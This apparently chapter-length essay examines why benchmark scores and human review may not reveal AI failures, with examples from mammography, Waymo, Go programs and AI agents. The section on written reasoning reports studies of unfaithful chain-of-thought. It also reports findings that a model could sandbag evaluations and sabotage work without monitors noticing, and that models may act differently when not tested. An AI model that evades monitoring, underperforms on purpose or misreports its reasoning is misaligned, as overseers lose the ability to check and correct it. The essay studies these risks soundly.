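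The network's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, counting only cancers found around the time of screening. So it ranked cases as well as before, but more of the scores were now above the threshold. Newer scanners may partly explain this. In the older data, the network had recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer machine and 6.3% of those screened on an earlier one from the same manufacturer. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' 4.7%.

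They could spot the problem within two weeks because recalls are common and easy to count. A rise in missed cancers would have taken much longer to notice. Screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London study, and in Britain a woman whose cancer it missed may not have another mammogram for three years.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Two models with the same test score can perform very differently after the same shift in the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out cases. Which one developers get may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random weights at the start of training.

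For a simple example, suppose that a disease shows up on scans as a shadow, s, and a fine texture, t. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and in the training images they always occur together. A model calculates

as + (1 − a)t

and reports the disease if the result is more than 0.5. Whenever s and t are equal, the result is the same for every value of a, so no test on such images can show which value the model uses. If a new scanner blurs the texture, t is always 0. A model with a = 0.9 still finds every case, and one with a = 0.1 finds none.

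D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in real networks. They trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. Then they tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs, on heavily altered copies, and on a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
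|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

*From D'Amour and colleagues. The standard deviation measures how much the networks differ from one another.*

The networks' accuracies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger classifier trained on far more photographs did much better on pixelated ones, with 55.5% accuracy. But the accuracies of retrained copies of it still varied far more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

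The group found the same pattern in ten networks that detect eye damage from diabetes. The ten performed similarly on images from the types of camera used in training but differed more on images from another type. With only 287 images from that type, somewhat more variation would be expected by chance, but a statistical test suggested that chance did not explain all of it (p = 0.007). The group also measured how strongly each language model's associations between professions and gender correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models that performed almost equally well on their training task.

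Underspecification and faulty data need different remedies. The hospital records behind the asthma rule would mislead any model trained on them, so training another copy would not help. When the procedure is underspecified, some copies may be fine, so developers can train several and use stress tests to choose among them. D'Amour and colleagues think choosing this way need not lower the ordinary score. Underspecification also means that an outside test covers only the copy tested, so if a developer retrains a network, the hospital has to repeat the test even if the data and the score are the same.

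### A small group with many errors

A model's lead over people can also disappear when one kind of patient becomes more common. Suppose a model is right in 96% of all test cases and people are right in 94%. Patients with metal implants make up 5% of the cases. For these patients, the model is right only 60% of the time and people are right 90% of the time. For everyone else, the model is therefore right 97.9% of the time and people 94.2%.

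Let a be the model's lead among patients without implants, about 3.7 points, and b the people's lead among patients with implants, which is 30 points. If a share s of all patients have implants, the model's overall lead is

a(1 − s) − bs

This is zero when s = a / (a + b) = 3.7 / 33.7, or about 11%. Above that share, people do better.

| Share of patients with implants | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
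|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| 11% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 20% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 92.5% |

*Invented figures.*

An orthopaedic hospital that relied on a general hospital's honestly reported test result could give its patients worse care, even though the model and its accuracy in each group were the same at both hospitals.

Even at the original hospital, the model may be the worse choice if errors in the small group of patients with implants do more harm. Among 1,000 patients there, the model makes 40 errors, 20 of them on patients with implants, while people make 60, only 5 of them on patients with implants. If an error on a patient with an implant is three times as harmful as any other, the model's errors count as 80 and people's as 70. The model does more harm overall whenever errors on patients with implants are more than about 2.3 times as harmful as other errors.

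If the hospital knows about the problem, it can send patients with implants to people and everyone else to the model. It would then get 97.5% of cases right, which is better than either choice alone. To do this, someone must have recorded who has an implant and checked that group's results separately. A test with 1,000 cases includes about 50 patients with implants, so Hoeffding's margin for them is a wide 19 points, but someone would probably still notice a gap of 30 points. If the group made up only 0.5% of patients, the test would include about five of them, and hardly anyone would notice the errors.

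### Repeated errors and rare ones

If a network has trouble reading scans that show implants, every hospital that uses it has the same problem, and a second copy of the network will miss the same things. A radiologist with this weakness doesn't affect patients at other hospitals, and a colleague may catch her mistake.

This can matter even if the average number of errors stays the same. Imagine 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that leads to 50 missed cancers. If the faults are independent, the hospitals together miss an average of 50 cancers a year and almost never more than 200. If the hospitals instead all use one network, which has a 1% chance per year of developing the fault, the average is still 50, but they miss none in 99 years out of 100 and 5,000 in the other year. A few good years would therefore be very weak evidence that the network was safe.

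A simple formula, the rule of three, shows how little a record without failures can prove. If a system fails in each case with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence, one sets this equal to 0.05. When p is small, the solution is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a particular kind of failure never occurs in 1,000 test cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a screening programme that reads 100,000 mammograms a year would have 300 such failures a year.

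Showing that a system almost never fails takes an enormous amount of testing. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this through testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. They therefore have to rely partly on analysing the design and adding backups. That analysis is much harder for a network whose method nobody can read.

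### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

The rule of three assumes that cases arrive at random, so it does not hold when someone deliberately looks for failures. In 2023, for example, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a strength well above that of the best human players, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

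The attacker's main strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring, a mistake that a human player would normally avoid. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs.

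The Go program KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but its weakness didn't show in its results against strong opponents, because they don't normally play in the way that exploits it. Repairing the weakness has been difficult. KataGo's developers trained it on positions from the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

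The result is less worrying for a hospital than for a bank that uses a model to detect fraud, because patients don't try to defeat the network that reads their scans. But a hospital can encounter an unusual kind of case by chance. A network that outperforms radiologists may misread some scans they find easy, just as KataGo could beat nearly everyone yet mishandle some positions a beginner would understand.

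### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, the kind of prospective trial that London wants, tested AI in Swedish breast screening and provides some of the strongest evidence that people can trust a model in practice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with a program called Transpara. The program scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

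The researchers checked early on that the new method was not missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 participants, radiologists using the program found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.1. In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, adds that the program cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

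Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The panel thinks most of the additional cancers were worth finding because they were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But harmless tumours can also be small and confined to the breast. A better measure is the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. If the program helps find dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

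In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases compared with 93. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the program if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The upper end of the interval is an increase of 18%, so the program narrowly passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

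Radiologists using the program found 80.5% of all known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers), compared with 73.8% without it. This rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, and healthy women were no more likely to be called back. However, only part of the rise reflects fewer interval cancers. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not all of them were dangerous.

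Still, a hospital can rely on this result more than on any benchmark score, because it comes from ordinary screening and covers what radiologists did with the program's advice. It supports the arrangement the researchers tested, in which a radiologist read every mammogram, but does not show that Transpara could work alone.

The trial also tested only one version of the program, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). The new version looks at least as good, but it sorts mammograms differently, so a hospital that followed the trial's rules with it would send a different set of women's mammograms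 to a second radiologist.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss what happens to trust when a program gives a new answer to the same input after an update and its users cannot tell why. Radiologists who have learned when to doubt a program may find that their experience no longer applies. Stopping all updates would not solve the problem, because a program that never changes will gradually fit its patients less well. Announcing every small change would overwhelm users. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest setting thresholds in advance and telling users when a change is large enough to affect how much they should rely on the program.

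### Driverless taxis and school buses

In MASAI, radiologists always made the final decision, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis mostly act on their own. Waymo (2026) reports that by the end of March its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. It also reports that they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

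By the end of June, according to Waymo, its cars had been in 55 fewer of the most serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes instead of about 58. With so few crashes, luck could have played a part. A true average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 could easily produce three, so the real reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The airbag comparison uses larger numbers, about 78 crashes where human drivers would have had 435.

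Waymo collected and analysed these data itself. Its earlier results were peer-reviewed, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a study of 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The comparison is with average human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. An alert, sober driver would be harder to beat, but average drivers are the ones who would otherwise be on the road, so this is the right comparison for most purposes.

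Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, after Texas officials had documented at least 19 violations, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Austin's school district had counted 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had counted nine. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped school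 buses since March.

Crash statistics could not have revealed this failure, because none of the roughly two dozen incidents in Austin led to a collision (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). By the rule of three, zero collisions in that many incidents is compatible with a collision risk of up to about one in eight each time a car passes a bus. The true risk is probably far lower, but the absence of collisions is weak evidence of that.

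It is not clear that people do better. Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Checking this would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass the stopped buses they meet, and the districts' counts don't show that. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes investigators' preliminary findings about an incident on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active, and the worker wrongly answered no. The Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the bus.

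Waymo's cars share their software, so they can all fail at once. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights went out and Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked other cars. One update can also reach every car, which should make mistakes easier to correct. But the school-bus violations continued after the update, and Waymo could only find out whether it had worked by putting the cars back on the road.

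### AI agents

People use general-purpose language models for almost anything, whereas a taxi has one job. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which can take actions such as searching the web, changing files or issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues think a single accuracy figure leaves out much of what matters about an agent. They also want to know whether it gives the same result each time, handles small changes, detects its own failures, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

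The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web searches and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in them. Every agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions.

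To measure how consistent an agent's results are, the researchers take the share of successful attempts at each task, p̂, and average this quantity over all tasks:

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent's consistency score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Two agents that are both right 80% of the time can therefore have different scores. Agent A might solve the same 80% of tasks on every attempt and never solve the others, which gives it a score of 1. Agent B might solve each task four times out of five, which gives it a score of 0.36. A company can learn which tasks to keep away from Agent A, but it cannot fully depend on Agent B for any task. If it gives Agent B the same task five days in a row, the chance of five successes is only 33%.

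Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Most agents still performed well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate, which helps users judge a model overall but not decide which answers to check. On GAIA, models' confidence had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. On τ-bench it generally had, but for most models it was still about as useful as a random guess.

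The researchers conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The size of the reliability gains depends partly on how they calculate the overall score. It had limited room to rise because it includes measures on which most models were already close to the maximum. It also leaves out safety, where recent models broke the rules much less often. The researchers had a good reason to report safety separately, since an average can hide a rare but disastrous action. They used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and relied on an older language model to judge whether agents had broken rules. The results on consistency are the most convincing because they come from repeating the same task. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so they may behave differently once the test is over.

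Rabanser and colleagues think how reliable an agent must be should depend on how independently it works. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest, they would accept it as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not as a system that acts alone.

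## Whether explanations and human reviewers catch the errors that tests miss

An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten can still be useful if the person reviewing its work notices the failures. The usual argument for relying on a model that outscored people also depends on people noticing, in time, the errors that the tests missed. Reviewers can read an explanation of the model's answer or use their own judgement, and researchers can study the network itself. These methods all catch some errors, but experiments suggest that they catch fewer than one might expect and that a reviewer can make a good model's results worse.

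### Readable models and apartment prices

One reason to prefer readable models, as Rudin does, is that people should be able to see when the models are wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who used a model to help them estimate the selling prices of New York apartments. The model multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's final estimate. The model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The researchers made sure that both versions gave the same estimates for nearly all the apartments, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the model looked to them.

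In the first experiment, participants guessed the price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see how the two-fact model worked were off by $132,000 on average when guessing its predictions, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But they followed good predictions no more closely than the other groups did.

The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers had invented one of them, so it had no true price. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see this corrected the price less than people who couldn't. With the two-fact model, their estimates averaged $1.48 million, compared with $1.36 million for people who saw only the model's price. For the other apartment, which was real, people who saw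 the model's workings made larger errors than people who didn't, and people who had no model came closest.

A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. But in the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes as well as anyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. To test this, they warned half the participants in the last experiment when an apartment was unusual. Without the warning, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million among those who saw the workings and $1.32 million among those who did not. With the warning, it was $1.27 million in both groups.

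The participants were laypeople using a very simple model for a short time, so doctors might respond differently to a model of disease. The experiment also gives a good reason to use readable models, because the researchers could tell which apartments the model would overprice by reading it and noticing the large amount it added for bathrooms. Reading the model helped people who were looking for its faults, as it helped the doctors who noticed the asthma rule, but it hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. A hospital should not expect busy clinicians to look for a model's faults while they are using it to make decisions about patients.

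### Highlighted images

Developers often explain an image classifier's output with a saliency map, which highlights the areas of the image that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that reflected that learning should have changed.

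The simplest kind of map did change. If S is the network's score for an answer and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, this map shows

∂S/∂xᵢ

for every pixel, which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. Guided Backpropagation starts from the same calculation but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the picture clearer. Its maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs no training. If a radiologist saw the outline of a tumour in such a map, it might be there only because the tumour has an outline in the scan.

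In another check, the group trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise digits. With some other methods, the values in the map changed a good deal, but the map still looked convincing.

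*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend partly on the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, both the simple maps and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and the maps differed visibly from those of an untrained network. The paper agrees that a map that ignores the network cannot help anyone find the network's faults, but it finds no reason in these checks to prefer the simple maps. It also points out that nobody knows what a correct map would look like. Even a good map shows only which part of the image the network responded to. If it highlights the lung, the network may have responded to pneumonia or to a tube that doctors insert in patients already being treated.

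### Reasoning that a model writes down

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer can look for a wrong step in this text, but it is more output from the same network and may not describe what led to the answer. For example, some models have written detailed reasoning about X-rays when they had not been given any.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers can add something to the prompt that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose A on the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern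 and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

Developers train newer models to write much longer reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 of these models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. When a hint changed the answer, models mentioned it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They mentioned hints that appealed to an earlier answer least often (35.5%). A model's family and training predicted how often it mentioned hints better than its size did. Earlier tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which Young also tested.

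Young also searched for keywords and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. He takes this to mean that the models suppress what they recognise. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint. All of these rates are approximate. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

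*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many explanations that leave out a hint are merely incomplete, not unfaithful, because a model that omits the hint on one attempt often mentions it on another. A doctor who explains a diagnosis doesn't list everything that influenced her either. With more attempts, models became much more likely to mention a professor's suggestion at least once, but hardly more likely to mention some other hints. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because more attempts give a model more chances to mention a hint. If a model has a 20% chance of mentioning a hint on each independent attempt, it will mention it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the figure is under 10%. The two kinds of hint could therefore differ only in how often models mention them. A reviewer usually sees one attempt, so an incomplete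 explanation can mislead her as badly as an unfaithful one.

The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that justified biased answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another and also when asked the reverse, giving plausible reasons each time. This was less common, but still happened, in models trained to reason at length.

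Even when the reasoning is honest, readers may not be able to tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model partway through a mathematics problem and letting it finish 50 times from that point. Let V(s) be the share of attempts that reach the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) the share that reach it once the next step, a, has been added. The importance of the step is

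A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one solution, the model wrote at two different steps that there might be a mistake worth checking for. The first step changed nothing, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models were poor at identifying the important steps from the text. A model trained to do this did fairly well on solutions with wrong final answers but still poorly on those with right ones.

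A low score on this measure does not prove that a step had no effect on the answer, because a step can score zero if the model would have written an equivalent one in its absence. Du and colleagues also used small models, most of which were not set to reason at length. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a reviewer can find the decisive step by reading.

Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no messages concealed in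 innocent-looking text. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging only if the flagging method catches misbehaviour equally well in both models. If it relies partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

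Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design in which data pass through the same layers several times, so the network can do more computation without producing more text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow Astra's example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

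### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI did this with CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions. CLIP classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a standard network trained on them. When the group examined single units inside CLIP, they found some that responded to the same thing in different forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the word "spider". This suggested that CLIP might mistake a written name for the object itself, so the group stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. The ImageNet score did not reveal this weakness because few ImageNet photographs contain misleading labels.

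Studying a model's internals can also teach people what it has learned. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues published an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They looked for patterns in its internal numbers that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept only patterns that a second network could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games. Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried new puzzles. All four improved. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the result is consistent with the retinal case, in which ophthalmologists learned to see differences that a network had found first.

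In a third study, a model gave a false account of its own method. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the standard school method. The answer was right, so an arithmetic test would not have revealed that the explanation was false.

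Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), describes a set of internal patterns, called the J-space, that correspond to things the model could put into words. Dehaene and Naccache write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that these patterns occur in a band of layers in the middle of the network. The model can use each pattern for many purposes, such as recalling France's capital, currency or continent once the pattern for France is active. Changing the patterns also changes how the model performs on reasoning tasks, which is better evidence that it uses them than a correlation would be. If these findings hold up, researchers could check for information that a model uses but leaves out of its written reasoning.

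The J-space covers only part of the model, however. Anthropic says it is not involved in most of what the model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. When the researchers blocked it, the model still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Examining the J-space would therefore miss a shortcut that never passes through it. Outside scrutiny is also limited so far. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with one of its researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their criticism is useful, but it is not an independent repetition of the experiments, which would require access to Claude's internals.

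Other methods have similar gaps. Lindsey's group got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt took hours of work. Schut's group deliberately kept only a small selection of patterns. Researchers can therefore identify particular faults, but they can't yet show that a large network has none. For a hospital, the main benefit is that each discovery suggests a test. For example, anyone can check a new network for the iPod mistake with a handwritten label.

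### When to overrule a better model

Whatever help she gets, a reviewer has to decide whether to change the model's answer. Suppose that a network answers yes or no for 1,000 scans and is right about 900 of them. Four reviewers check its work:

| What the reviewer does | Wrong answers she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% |
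| Always uses her own reading, which is right 80% of the time | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80% |
| Overrules a few answers, mostly wrong ones | 30 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 92.1% |
| Overrules a few more, with less success | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 88.5% |

*Invented figures. The second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the network's.*

The second reviewer corrects far more of the network's errors than the others do, yet she gets the worst result. The third does best, although she leaves 70 errors in place. In general, if the network is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer overrules a share c of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones, the final accuracy is

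a + (1 − a)c − as

She improves on the network only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the network is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely. Over 1,000 answers, a reviewer who overrules 30% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones would correct 30 errors and add nine with the first network. With the second, she would correct six and add about ten, so she would make the results slightly worse even though her skill is the same.

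If a missed cancer does much more harm than a false alarm, a reviewer who only changes "no" to "yes" may be worth having even though she lowers overall accuracy.

A reviewer needs information that the network lacks or misuses to overrule it selectively. She may know that the patient has an implant, or see that the image is blurred. If she has only the same scan and reads it less accurately than the network does, she has little basis for deciding when to overrule it. A warning that a case is unusual helped people in the apartment experiment, and a hospital could give its radiologists a similar warning.

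### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Reviewers often correct too little of a model's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for it. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated each one on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

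| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*From Dratsch and colleagues.*

Experience helped, but it did not fully protect even the best group from wrong suggestions. Of the 40 mammograms, 28 came with a correct suggestion, so these rates mean that the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced ones about 62%. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right answer 70% of the time. The very experienced radiologists therefore gained about as much by rejecting wrong suggestions as they lost by rejecting correct ones, and the inexperienced ones would have done better by accepting them all. These figures do not show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions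 the radiologists would have misjudged without any suggestion, so their lower accuracy on those 12 may be partly because the cases were hard.

A later trial, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in 2025, had the comparison group that such a claim needs. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received only sound advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training evidently wasn't enough to stop the bad advice from lowering scores, though the trial does not show how the doctors would have done without it.

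Both experiments made errors much more common than they would be in a good system. This may make reviewers look better than they are, because people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If errors in a network's answers are equally rare, a reviewer who hasn't seen one for weeks may well miss the next.

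### People and AI together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the system, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better. Explanations and confidence scores made no clear difference to these results.

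If a hospital's radiologists now work alone, adding a network will probably help, as it did in the Swedish breast screening trial. If the hospital is choosing between a network with a reviewer and a more accurate network without one, the average result of the 106 experiments favours leaving the reviewer out. But most of those experiments measured accuracy on fixed sets of cases, so they could not show how much a reviewer helps when a new scanner changes the images and the network starts to fail.

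*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* defines complementarity as a person and an AI system making fewer errors together than either would alone. People can establish this only afterwards, when they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to believe the system or herself about the patient in front of her. A team that makes fewer errors overall may still make more for a particular group of patients, and the improvement may not justify the extra time and attention.

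Attempts to help people use advice more selectively have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Changes such as adding explanations improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad in seven of them, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the experiments involved novices, so the review provides little evidence about specialists.

### What happens to reviewers over time

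A reviewer who can overrule a network today may be less able to do so after years of relying on it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this within months at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced a system that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the system.

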